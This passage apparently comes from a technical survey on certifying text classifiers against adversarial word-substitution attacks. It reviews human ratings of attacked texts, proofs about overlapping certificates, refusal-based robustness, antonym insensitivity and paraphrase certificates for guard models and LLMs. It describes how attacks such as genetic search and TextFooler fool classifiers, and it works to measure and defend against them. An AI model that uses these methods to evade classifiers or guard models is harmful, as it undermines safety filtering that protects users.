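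The independence assumption could make the estimate too high or too low. Hauser and colleagues argue that the true share of valid texts is probably lower, partly because they expect readers to reject some texts whose replacements are all acceptable individually. But if valid replacements cluster in certain texts, the true share is higher. Suppose that in half of the texts, 48% of the replacements are valid, and in the other half, none are. The overall share of valid replacements is still 24%, but 11.5% of texts with two replacements are fully valid, twice the earlier figure.

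More importantly for anchoring, the calculation measures the growing chance that a text contains at least one single-word error, not how far its meaning has drifted. Under this definition, a text is valid if each replacement is acceptable on its own, however far the whole has moved from the original. Hauser and colleagues expect readers to reject some of these texts, which is the drift hypothesis, but they assume this without testing it.

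### Readers' ratings of whole texts

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest study of whole texts. In it, 378 people judged over 3,000 texts of up to 50 words, including original film and business reviews and versions altered by nine attacks. One of these, the faster genetic attack (FGA), is based on Jia and colleagues' work, so its outputs are the closest these studies come to a sample from an anchored set.

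Participants first labeled the sentiment of each text. Later they saw altered texts beside their originals and rated whether the meaning was preserved, from 1 ("no") through 2 ("somehow") and 3 ("almost") to 4 ("yes"). The table compares their ratings with those from the earlier studies. Its last column converts each average to a common scale from 0 (the worst possible answer) to 100 (the best).

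| Study and attack | Question | Average | Out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues, genetic attack | How similar? (1 = very similar, 4 = very different) | 2.23 | 59 |
| Morris and colleagues, genetic attack | Is the meaning preserved? (1 to 5) | 2.70 | 43 |
| Morris and colleagues, TextFooler | Same question | 3.28 | 57 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues, FGA | Is the meaning preserved? (1 to 4) | 2.67 | 56 |
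| Dyrmishi and colleagues, TextFooler | Same question | 2.47 | 49 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues, all nine attacks | Same question | 2.11 | 37 |

FGA had the highest rating of the nine attacks, but its average fell short of "almost". It preserved sentiment better, with participants giving its texts the original label in 84.2% of cases, compared with 88.8% for unaltered texts. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only about 100 judgments of FGA's texts, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Across all nine attacks, participants gave the original label in 71.9% of cases, and for the two worst attacks in 55.4%, little better than guessing.

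These results support the claim that anchored replacements usually keep a review's label, but not the stronger claim that they keep its meaning.

### How the question affects the answer

Jin and colleagues asked judges whether TextFooler's altered film-review sentences were similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the originals. Counting "ambiguous" as half, the average was 91 out of 100. Morris and colleagues asked whether the same attack preserved meaning in sentences from the same collection, and the average was 3.37 on a scale of 1 to 5, equivalent to 59 out of 100. The attacks targeted different classifiers, so the sentences weren't the same, but the difference in questions probably explains much of the 32-point gap. Morris and colleagues also highlighted the differences between the two texts, which makes a changed word hard to overlook.

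Text length also affects similarity ratings. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) had workers rate the similarity of two identical texts as a control. The paper suggests that workers find it harder to tell whether two texts are identical when the texts are as long as IMDB reviews. A rating of a long review may therefore partly measure how carefully people read it.

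*Swords* (2021), a benchmark for single-word replacements, tests for more than preserved meaning by asking annotators whether they would consider using the replacement if they were writing the sentence. "Murdered on a tiny budget" would fail that test even if the annotator guessed what it meant.

People who answer the same question also disagree. Morris and colleagues collected ten ratings for each pair of texts, and on average only about five of the ten raters chose the most common answer on the five-point scale. An average near the middle of the scale can therefore come from a split between raters who think the meaning was preserved and raters who think it wasn't.

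### Ratings and the number of words changed

Dyrmishi and colleagues come closest to measuring how texts degrade as more words are changed. They grouped their texts into eight bands by the share of words changed, from up to 5% to between 35% and 40%, and tested whether that share correlated with participants' responses. As the share rose, participants rated the altered texts as less clear and less faithful to the original meaning. The share had no detectable effect on whether participants gave the original label.

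The mix of attacks explains only a small part of the decline in meaning. FGA and another genetic attack had the two highest ratings, and neither changed more than 20% of the words, so the bands above 20% contained only lower-rated attacks. If the number of changes had no effect within any attack, weighting each attack's average rating by the number of ratings it received would give an average of about 2.13 in the bands up to 20% and 2.04 above that. This difference of 0.09 is probably too small to produce the correlation by itself.

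However, the decline would occur even if acceptable replacements never added up to an unacceptable change. A text with more replacements is more likely to contain a bad one, such as "machine" for "team", and one such error can ruin the text's meaning.

The lack of an effect on labels is also hard to interpret, because the attack, not the researchers, determines how many words change in each text. Attacks tend to change more words when the classifier's prediction is harder to flip, which is probably the case for clearly positive or negative texts. The most heavily altered texts may therefore have been the clearest to begin with, which could hide a real effect.

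In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), volunteers agreed with the original label for 77% of altered AG News items and 84% of altered items from MNLI, an entailment dataset like SNLI. The paper attributes the difference to the larger share of changed words in AG News, but the two datasets also involve different tasks, which could also contribute to the difference.

None of these studies isolated drift. Doing so would require taking replacements that people had approved one at a time, putting one, two, four or eight of them into the same text, and asking about the meaning each time. Individually approved replacements can fail when combined, as in the contradiction about the water, but no one has measured how often they do.

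### Texts that fooled the classifier and texts that didn't

Nearly all these ratings are of successful attacks, which overrepresent texts whose true label has changed. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) reports that as attacks succeeded more often, people found the altered texts harder to read.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ran four attacks on 170 IMDB reviews and asked crowdworkers to make their own word substitutions. Other people then rated the sentiment of every result, including failed attempts. The "genetic" attack is also the version based on Jia and colleagues' work.

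| Who chose the replacements | Sentiment kept when the classifier was fooled | Sentiment kept when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 86% | 98% |
| BAE | 82% | 97% |
| Crowdworkers | 58% | 90% |

Among texts that kept their sentiment, the genetic attack changed 14.0% of words in its failed attempts and 6.9% in its successful ones. The failed attempts were still the safer group, so the selection of texts mattered more here than the number of words changed.

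The right-hand column is the better guide to certified sets, because no text in such a set fools the classifier, and its results for the genetic attack are reassuring. The comparison is weaker because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts with an exactly neutral average rating, the ones most likely to have lost their sentiment, and because their classifier was trained normally. If certifiable training has taught a classifier to ignore differences between listed words, its unchanged answer is weaker evidence about the true label.

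In the same study, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies" in a review, which reverses the phrase's meaning, but readers still rated the whole review as very negative. Readers also found the texts less natural as the share of replaced words rose, with a correlation of −0.31. This agrees with Dyrmishi and colleagues' finding that heavier changes make a text worse without changing its label.

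### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent results vary even more widely, mainly because the tasks and the methods of choosing replacements differ. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports the lowest rate of preserved meaning. Human judges found that only 7% of its altered texts from a fact-checking collection kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. The attack takes replacements from a language model's predictions and can also delete words, so its outputs fall outside any synonym-based perturbation set. The task is still a useful contrast with film reviews, because a factual claim has few redundant words to preserve its meaning when a word is replaced.

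*Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) reports much higher figures for questions in which an attack replaced individual tokens (words or parts of words) and a language model screened the results. Human annotators reviewed 50 questions from each of three collections and found the meaning preserved in 98%, 94% and 88% of them. They judged whether the meaning differed substantially, a more lenient standard than the question Morris and colleagues asked. The screening also matters because it checks the whole altered question and can reject a bad combination of replacements that each look harmless.

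*perturber* (2026) describes a service that makes small changes to prompts. A language model rated 74% of texts with word-level changes as having the same meaning as the originals, compared with 100% of texts with only formatting changes. The service doesn't select outputs for fooling a classifier, so such selection can't explain the 26% loss. However, the figure covers several kinds of word-level change and depends on one model's ratings.

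### Anchored and chained attacks compared

None of these studies compares anchored and chained replacements with everything else held equal. The nearest comparison comes from Morris and colleagues' ratings for IMDB, where the genetic attack averaged 2.70 and TextFooler 3.41. Only the genetic attack, as published, can chain replacements. It scored worse even though it limits each replacement more strictly, which is consistent with meaning drifting through chains.

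Morris and colleagues suggest instead that TextFooler did better because it also checks whole sentences with an encoder. The two attacks also targeted different classifiers, and the paper doesn't report how many words changed more than once. If the researchers ran the version in their own software library, which forbids repeated changes, no word changed more than once.

TextFooler can also be used to compare results across studies. The genetic attack scored 0.71 points below TextFooler in Morris and colleagues' study, but the anchored version, FGA, scored 0.20 points above it in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study. Anchoring could explain this reversal, but FGA may also have scored higher because it changed fewer words. In the later study, it could change at most 20% of the words, while TextFooler could change up to 40%.

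## What follows when certified sets overlap

Anchoring keeps chains of substitutions out of each perturbation set, but the sets of different sentences can still overlap. Suppose a classifier has a certificate at "The film was good" and another at "The film was fair", and both sets contain "The film was decent". The classifier must then give all three sentences the same label, even if "fair" isn't on the list for "good". With enough overlapping certificates, the classifier must give every sentence in a chain the same label, even if anchoring excludes that chain from every set.

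### A proof that certificates everywhere make the prediction constant

Draw a graph with one point for each sentence, and link every sentence *x* to the other members of its perturbation set *B*(*x*). A connected component of this substitution graph contains all the sentences that paths of links join together, whichever way the links point. If a classifier *f* has a valid certificate at every sentence, it gives the same label to every sentence in a component. The proof takes three steps:

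1. Take any two sentences in the same component. Some path *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>k</sub> joins them, with a link between each sentence and the next.
2. A link means that one of the two sentences is in the other's perturbation set. The certificate at that other sentence then guarantees that *f* gives both the same label.
3. Therefore *f*(*x*<sub>0</sub>) = *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) = … = *f*(*x*<sub>k</sub>).

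If certificates link a chain of sentences, the first and last must get the same label, but they may differ in meaning even if each sentence means nearly the same as the next. This holds even when the substitution lists aren't symmetric, because one certificate per link is enough.

A count budget doesn't limit what the certificates imply together either, though it does limit what each one covers. If the lists depend only on the word, a budget of one produces the same components as no budget, because an attacker can make any larger change one word at a time.

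Certificates from randomized smoothing are slightly weaker here, because each has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 1%, the probability that all the certificates in a chain of 20 are valid is at least 80%.

Similar results exist for other kinds of input. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, consider strings of bits and point out that if the regions around the data points join up, only a constant labeling can be perfectly robust. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, study classifiers whose inputs are real numbers and conclude that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile". That conclusion is too strong for text, because real numbers form a single connected space while sentences fall into separate components. A text classifier could be certified on every sentence and still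 be useful if all the sentences in each component deserved the same label.

### A row of words from "good" to "poor"

Suppose the sentence "The film was ___" can end with one of six words, listed in order: "good", "decent", "fair", "average", "mediocre" and "poor". Suppose also that each word's substitution list contains only the words next to it, and that the classifier labels the first three sentences positive and the last three negative.

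| Last word | Alternatives | Prediction | Can it have a certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | decent | Positive | Yes |
| decent | good, fair | Positive | Yes |
| fair | decent, average | Positive | No |
| average | fair, mediocre | Negative | No |
| mediocre | average, poor | Negative | Yes |
| poor | mediocre | Negative | Yes |

If all six sentences had certificates, the classifier would have to call "The film was poor" positive or "The film was good" negative. Wherever the boundary falls, the two sentences next to it lose their certificates. One-way lists can reduce this loss. If "fair" were not on the list for "average", only "The film was fair" would lack a certificate.

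### The components of real word lists

Jia and colleagues' large class of linked words includes both "good" and "terrible". Without the language-model filter, a chain of word substitutions therefore connects "The film was good" to "The film was terrible". A classifier that labels these two sentences differently must lack a certificate for at least one sentence on every such chain.

The same reasoning applies to longer texts. In the unfiltered graph, a path joins two texts exactly when they have the same length and their words at each position belong to the same class. A classifier with a certificate for every text could therefore use only the text's length and the class of each word. Jia and colleagues rejected this design because it loses too much information, but no other design can have a certificate for every text.

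In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) built such a classifier for typing errors. They took 100,000 common words and linked any two that a single typing error could turn into the same string. Before BERT processed a text, their program replaced each word with the most frequent word in its group of directly or indirectly linked words. Over six language tasks, average accuracy on unaltered text fell from 86.2% to 72.7%, but average robust accuracy was 70.0%, even when every word could contain an error.

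Jones and colleagues then gave up complete stability by splitting the components into smaller clusters, so some typing errors could change BERT's input. The smaller clusters raised average accuracy on unaltered text to 76.1% and robust accuracy to 71.3%.

The method's developers expect it to extend easily to synonyms, but it could lose more information there. Typing errors link words such as "bad" and "bed", which the surrounding words can often tell apart. Synonym lists link words that fit the same contexts, so the rest of the sentence may not show whether the original word was "good" or "terrible".

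### Why certified accuracy doesn't reveal the gap

Researchers measure certified accuracy on test sentences, not on their neighbors. If the test set contained only "The film was good" and "The film was poor", the classifier above could score 100% even though a third of the sentences in the row have no certificate.

Word substitutions preserve length, so they can't connect two reviews of different lengths. Two reviews of the same length have overlapping product sets only if their synonym sets share a word at every position, which must be very rare for reviews of about 229 words. The certificates at test reviews therefore hardly constrain one another, and a model can have high certified accuracy on a real test set and still have many similar gaps between the reviews.

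A certificate for one sentence also doesn't certify its neighbors. The certificate for "The film was decent" guarantees that "The film was fair" gets the same label, but it doesn't give the second sentence a certificate of its own. This matters in deployment because the classifier receives only the submitted text, which an attacker may have changed. If that text has a certificate and the substitution lists are symmetric, the original has the same label. If the lists are one-way, the certificate may not cover the original.

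Researchers could measure the gap by certifying the neighbors of test sentences too. Jia and colleagues computed 1,000 certificates in five seconds. A review with 33 replaceable words and eight alternatives for each has 264 single-word variants, and certifying them all at that speed would take just over a second.

A sentence without a certificate may still keep its correct label under most word substitutions. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) randomly sampled perturbation sets to estimate how much of each set keeps the correct label. Attacks fooled BERT on more than 89.7% of IMDB reviews by changing 4.5 words on average. Yet in more than 90.66% of the perturbation sets, a randomly chosen version had a probability above 0.9 of keeping its label. Most rewordings near a gap may therefore be harmless, but this doesn't protect against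 an attacker who searches for the exceptions.

### Unnatural text and the language-model filter

A certificate at a natural sentence also covers any nonsense in its perturbation set. If two natural sentences have certificates and their sets share a nonsense sentence, the model must give both the same label. A chain from "good" to "terrible" probably passes through nonsense sentences, which arguably need no certificates of their own. With symmetric lists, leaving them uncertified breaks the chain only where two of them are adjacent.

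The objection has some force. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that earlier impossibility proofs can fail when real data occupy only small regions of the input space. A text classifier could likewise be certified at every natural text if the gaps fell only at texts nobody writes. However, a reviewer might write any of the six sentences about the film, so that chain has a gap at a natural sentence.

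The language-model filter can't completely remove the link between two words that are on each other's lists. Whenever it rejects a replacement, it accepts the reverse one, and the proof needs only one direction. The filter can remove a link completely only if the link was already one-way, which can happen because of the limit of eight neighbors. Jia and colleagues didn't measure whether removing those one-way links would split their large class.

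The two objections are stronger together. When the filter allows a substitution in only one direction, that direction is from the less likely sentence to the more likely one, so the proof relies on a certificate at the less likely sentence. A defender who certifies only likely sentences doesn't need that certificate. But the objections don't rule out chains in which every sentence is about equally likely. The filter allows a replacement to make the window up to 148 times less likely, and swapping "decent", "fair" and "average" in a sentence about a film probably changes the probability by much less than that.

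### Letting the classifier refuse

A classifier can avoid the contradiction by leaving some sentences unlabeled. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an output, ⊥, that means "no label". They call a classifier globally robust if any two inputs within a distance ε of each other get the same label, unless at least one of them gets ⊥.

This condition is not transitive. If the classifier refuses to label "The film was fair", it can label the "decent" version positive and the "average" version negative without violating the condition. The proof that the label stays constant therefore no longer applies.

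Leino and colleagues build the refusal into the network with Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant *K*<sub>i</sub> limits how much the score for label *i* can change per unit of distance in the input. If label *j* has the highest score, *s*<sub>j</sub>, the network answers only when

*s*<sub>j</sub> > *s*<sub>i</sub> + (*K*<sub>i</sub> + *K*<sub>j</sub>)ε for every other label *i*

Suppose the two scores are 3 and 1 and both constants are 2. With ε = 0.4, the right-hand side is 2.6, so the network answers. With ε = 0.6, the right-hand side is 3.4, so the network refuses.

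A network that refused everything would meet the definition, so training always counts refusal as an error. This pushes refusals toward inputs that don't occur in the data. On images of handwritten digits, the method correctly classified and certified 63% of test images at a distance of 1.58, the best result at the time.

Text certificates can serve the same purpose if a program answers only when it finds one. With Jia and colleagues' convolutional network, the program would correctly classify 74.2% of unaltered IMDB reviews and either misclassify the rest or give no answer. In the row of six words, it would give no answer for "fair" and "average". Any two sentences it labels differently would then be at least three hops apart, consistent with Leino and colleagues' proof that certified points with different labels are more than 2ε apart.

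An attacker can no longer reverse the answer but can still force a refusal, for instance by changing "decent" to "fair". How much this matters depends on how the system handles refusals. If a spam filter delivers every message it refuses to classify, a spammer can get a message through by forcing a refusal.

Later work replaces the refusal with a confidence threshold. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) measures confidence by how far the winning score exceeds the next best, and looks for the lowest threshold above which no permitted change alters the label. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) likewise allows the label to change where confidence is low. For the film sentences, this would require low confidence at "fair" and "average", which seems right for such lukewarm words.

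Leino and colleagues' construction depends on correct Lipschitz constants. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that the construction's method for computing these constants isn't guaranteed to give valid upper bounds, and provides a program that a proof checker has verified. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), once the constant is known, a certificate takes no more computation than running the network once. That review states that standard layers have such constants but excludes attention layers from the statement, so the method doesn't carry over directly to BERT.

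### Certificates that cover a change of label

A valid certificate can also cover sentences that should get different labels. On SST-2, RanMASK can certify a prediction against changes to any two words, whatever the replacements. A certificate for "a gripping film" therefore also covers "a tedious film", so the classifier gives both the same label and must get one wrong.

If two sentences of the same length differ in at most 2*d* words, some sentence is within *d* changes of both. The two can therefore both have certificates for *d* changes only if they have the same label. With *d* = 2, this applies to any two sentences of the same length that differ in four words or fewer, so all four-word sentences with such certificates must have the same label. If "The film was good" and "The film was terrible" both have one, at least one of them is labeled incorrectly.

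Gourdeau and colleagues distinguish two definitions of robustness, and the difference explains the conflict. Under the "constant in the ball" definition, a classifier must give every altered input the original's label. Under the "exact in the ball" definition, it must give each altered input that input's own true label. Certificates for text use the constant version, which doesn't require knowing the true label of every altered text, but even a perfect classifier can fail it. For example, if the true label is whether a string contains an odd number of ones, flipping any bit changes the label, so a perfect classifier fails at every input. A short review with only one judgment word is close to this case, because replacing that word can reverse the verdict.

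### Certified errors on images

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested certificates of this kind on handwritten digits by looking for small changes that alter the digit a person sees but not the classifier's answer. Their program found the training image of a different digit that was closest to the original after small rotations and shifts, then moved the original toward it. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labeled the results, and the researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit.

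When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 of the range from black to white, the program succeeded on 37% of images and the researcher on 88%. One defense was proven to be at least 87% accurate under changes of that size. On the program's 100 images, the defense's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, the defense agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but many of the images it covered now showed a different digit.

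Robust training also made these errors more common. On the program's successful images at 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five robust networks. Even networks trained for changes below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one, so a smaller set doesn't fully remove the effect.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding an ideal measure of distance is as hard as the classification task. Under such a measure, every input would be closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one, so a program could label a new input by finding the nearest labeled example. For text, a designer can avoid label changes by keeping the substitution lists short, but it is hard to include all the harmless rewordings as well.

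### Antonyms after synonym training

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, asked whether training against synonym swaps makes a text classifier ignore changes that matter. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with SAFER's random replacements, then ran two attacks. The synonym attack could replace any number of words and succeeded if the prediction changed. The antonym attack replaced one word with an antonym from WordNet and succeeded if the prediction stayed the same. In one example, BERT still labeled two questions as duplicates after the antonym attack changed "difference" to "sameness" in one of them.

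The datasets contain pairs of sentences, and replacing a word with its antonym is likely to change the relation between the two. MNLI and SNLI test entailment, while QQP (questions from Quora) and MRPC test whether two texts are paraphrases. The table gives attack success rates in percent, so lower is better. The "Balanced" columns show results for the training method that Chen and colleagues propose.

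| Task and model | Antonym, normal | Antonym, SAFER | Antonym, Balanced | Synonym, normal | Synonym, SAFER | Synonym, Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | 57.5 | 63.3 | 34.3 | 36.6 | 10.6 | 25.7 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 55.9 | 67.2 | 33.0 | 30.9 | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| QQP, BERT | 44.9 | 50.1 | 16.2 | 21.2 | 4.8 | 15.7 |
| QQP, RoBERTa | 40.5 | 46.1 | 13.0 | 18.9 | 4.9 | 16.9 |
| MRPC, BERT | 67.8 | 77.2 | 45.2 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
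| SNLI, BERT | 69.9 | 72.1 | 44.2 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 15.5 |

SAFER training increased the antonym errors in every row, by 2 to 11 percentage points. But normally trained models already made these errors in 41% to 70% of cases, so most of the insensitivity was present without robust training. SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text stayed close to that of normal training, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the increase.

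Chen and colleagues assumed that the antonyms changed the true label and didn't have people check. They acknowledge that some antonyms don't change it. For example, replacing "great" with "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" may leave the advice to go out intact. The antonym rates in the table are therefore probably too high, although this affects all three training methods.

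The word lists may also explain part of the increase. Chen and colleagues took synonyms from GloVe vectors and don't mention counter-fitting, so some of the words they treated as synonyms may have been antonyms. Training would then have taught the models to ignore the changes that the second attack makes. Better lists might reduce the effect.

Other results suggest the trade-off isn't inevitable. A different method, which trains on successful synonym attacks, left BERT's antonym errors on MNLI almost unchanged at 56.5% and reduced those on QQP to 36.3%. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead of substituting an antonym, they found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI.

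Their balanced training moves the model's internal vector for a text closer to the vector for a version with synonyms swapped in, and away from the vector for a version with antonyms swapped in. It produced far fewer antonym errors than normal training but lost much of SAFER's protection against synonym swaps. Training and testing used the same kind of antonym swap, so the gain may not extend to other changes of meaning. The method provides no certificate for synonym or antonym swaps.

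## Alternatives to counting changed words

Many of the problems described so far come from the perturbation set and would remain even with a perfect method of proof. A designer could try to define a better set by changing the substitution lists, the budget or the kind of object that the certificate covers. Each change limits a different source of drift, and some make the certificate much harder to compute.

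### Removing and adding sentences

A certificate for a perturbation set also holds for every subset of it, because the prediction is the same for every sentence in the set. Removing bad sentences therefore never invalidates a certificate, but adding sentences can, because the proof didn't cover them.

Suppose that "chilly" can replace either adjective in "The water was cool, not cold". The product set then has four sentences, including the contradiction "The water was chilly, not chilly". A classifier's certificate for all four still holds after a designer removes the contradiction. But if the classifier changes its answer only at the contradiction, a method that works on all four sentences will not certify the classifier, even though its answer is the same for the other three.

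If a perturbation set includes a sentence that contradicts the original, removing that sentence from the stated guarantee doesn't change the classifier. A classifier trained on the full set has still learned to give the contradiction the original's label. To avoid that, the designer has to remove the sentence before training.

### Synonym lists that depend on the sentence

The synonym set *S*(*x*, *i*) can depend on the whole original sentence, so the same word can have different lists in different sentences. A program could identify the sense of each word and keep only the synonyms for that sense. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", the program would keep "commend" and drop "urge". Jia and colleagues' language-model filter is a milder version of this, and Xu and colleagues also check their lists with a language model.

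Once the original sentence fixes the substitution lists, the word at each position can still vary independently. The perturbation set is therefore a product set, and interval bound propagation (IBP) works as before, with smaller boxes.

Better substitution lists mainly prevent single-word errors. They also lower τ, which lowers the drift limit *R*τ. If τ fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the limit for ten replacements would fall from 5.0 to 3.0, but it would still grow with every further change. Substitutions could also still interact, since "chilly" suits both "cool" and "cold" in the sense the sentence uses.

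Few of a word's nearest neighbors are dictionary synonyms in the right sense, so a strict dictionary test would empty most of the substitution lists. The certificate would then cover little besides the original sentence. The program that identifies word senses also makes mistakes, which can let in wrong words and exclude good ones.

Making the noise sets depend on context would cause a further problem for randomized smoothing. SAFER randomizes the text it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. Replacing one word could then change the noise sets of the unchanged words beside it, but SAFER's formula relies on those sets staying the same. A designer can avoid this by certifying against the larger lists that ignore context. The certificate then also covers the sense-specific lists, provided they only remove words from the larger ones.

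### A budget for total distance

A distance budget adds up the distance between each original word and its replacement and limits the total to some amount *C*, whereas a count budget limits the number of replacements. If vector distance measured differences in meaning, a distance budget would directly limit the total drift across positions, however many words changed.

The linear bounds of Xu and colleagues can express a distance budget, but a box can't, for the same reason that it can't express a count. Under a linear bound, each replacement lowers the score by a fixed amount, regardless of the other positions. The worst case is the combination of replacements that lowers the score the most while keeping the total distance at or below *C*. Finding it is a version of the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit into a bag of limited capacity. In this version,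 at most one item can come from each position.

Xu and colleagues' dynamic program for counts extends to this problem if the costs are whole numbers. Choose a small unit, such as 0.1, and round every distance down to a whole number of units. Let *c*<sub>i</sub>(*w*) be the rounded cost of putting *w* at position *i*, and let *g*(*i*, *k*) be the lowest value of the constant *b* plus the first *i* contributions at a total cost of at most *k* units. Start with *g*(0, *k*) = *b*. Then *g*(*i*, *k*) is the smaller of

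- *g*(*i* − 1, *k*) + *a*<sub>i</sub>·φ(*x*<sub>i</sub>), which keeps word *i*, and
- the minimum of *g*(*i* − 1, *k* − *c*<sub>i</sub>(*w*)) + *a*<sub>i</sub>·φ(*w*) over all alternatives *w* that cost at most *k*.

Rounding down is safe because the calculation still includes every permitted sentence, and possibly a few that slightly exceed the budget. Rounding up could leave out permitted sentences and make the certificate invalid.

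Take the earlier linear classifier, which gives a sentence a score of 1.5. Suppose that each of the four positions has one alternative, that these lower the score by 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and that their distances are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With units of 0.1, the lowest possible scores are:

| Words considered | *C* = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
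| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

With *C* = 0.5, the worst case is 0.5, which comes from changing the last three words. Taking the largest drops first works for a count budget, but here it would use the whole budget on the first word and stop at 0.6, which is too high to be a valid lower bound.

The two kinds of budget permit different edits:

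| Positions changed | Total distance | Score | Allowed with *R* = 2? | Allowed with *C* = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| All four | 1.0 | −0.4 | No | No |

A program can also impose both budgets by tracking the count and the distance together. In this example, the worst case would then be 0.6.

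The calculation takes little compute, about 311,000 steps for a 229-word review with eight alternatives per word, a budget of 1.5 and units of 0.01. Rounding to these units adds less than 0.01 per changed word, so a sentence with ten changes could exceed the budget, but by less than 0.1.

The weak point is the vector distance, which would often be smaller between "vote" and "voted" than between "vote" and a good synonym. A designer could instead base the weights on human ratings or give higher weights to words that express a judgment. If each replacement with "chilly" had a weight of 0.3, a limit of 0.5 on the total would exclude "The water was chilly, not chilly" while allowing either replacement alone. But it would also exclude harmless pairs with the same total, because the method adds up the weights without checking how the words fit together.

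### Testing the whole sentence

A rule that excludes the contradiction but keeps harmless pairs that score the same must depend on both replacements together. One option is to keep an altered sentence only if it passes a test that compares it with the original. The test could use a similarity model, a language model that rates the two texts, or an entailment model that checks whether each sentence follows from the other. An entailment model should reject the contradiction, which doesn't follow from the original. In principle, such a test can limit every kind of drift because it applies to the finished sentence.

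However, the sentences that pass the test don't form a product set. Whether "chilly" may replace "cold" now depends on what has replaced "cool", so a program can't find the worst word at each position separately. It could certify the whole product set and rely on the subset rule, but then the test wouldn't make the certificate any easier to obtain. To benefit from the test, the program would have to find the classifier's worst answer among the sentences that pass a second neural network's test.

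When only a few words may change, a program can check every version. A review with 33 replaceable words and eight alternatives for each has 34,057 versions with at most two changes. The program could run the test on all of them and the classifier on those that pass. Allowing three changes raises the number to 2.8 million, which would take a lot of computation if the test were a large language model.

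Errors in the test also weaken the guarantee. If the test wrongly accepts a sentence, the certificate has to cover a sentence whose meaning has changed, and an attacker can use any sentence the test wrongly rejects without violating the guarantee. Sentence encoders are bad at separating synonyms from antonyms, and Casadio and colleagues found further weaknesses when they filtered rewordings using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.6.

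The study's rewordings of questions about whether the user is talking to a machine included six kinds of word change, one of which added or removed a negation. One encoder accepted 99.2% of all the word changes, so most of the negated questions probably passed. For example, "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still asks about the system's identity, so it keeps its label, but its meaning has changed. The share accepted also varied with the encoder, from 67% to 82% across three encoders for rewordings by a language model.

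### Certifying paraphrases

A language model can also write whole paraphrases, which avoids word lists. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) does this for guard models, which classify a chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe. A language model rewrites each answer, and a judge model discards the versions that change the meaning. The method uses the remaining paraphrases to test and train the guard model for consistency, but it does not certify robustness.

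*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a certificate based on a fixed list of paraphrases. The certificate counts how many of them get the same answer from a yes-or-no classifier and requires the margin to exceed a threshold. In one pilot, GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases for each of 209 questions, along with 15 edits meant to change the meaning, and a panel of three language models judged the results. Since each paraphrase comes directly from the original question, drift can't build up over successive rewrites, and the judges can reject bad combinations of words. But the certificate covers only the listed paraphrases, so the classifier could still answer differently on an unlisted one.

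Other work replaces the list with a probability distribution. *BEAVER* (2025) computes exact limits for each prompt and then draws 300 prompts at random to estimate how often a model is risky. In its privacy test, a prompt counted as risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of giving out an email address from a leaked collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in the distribution were risky for each of five models.

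This kind of guarantee limits the share of paraphrases that the model gets wrong but doesn't rule them out. If the model gives the right answer on all of 300 randomly drawn paraphrases, then with 95% confidence it gives a wrong answer on fewer than 1% of the paraphrases in the distribution, but an attacker needs only one of those.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) also certifies against random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning. It finds that such changes can shift a model's average output in a consistent direction. Correcting for this shift increased the share of examples that could be certified.

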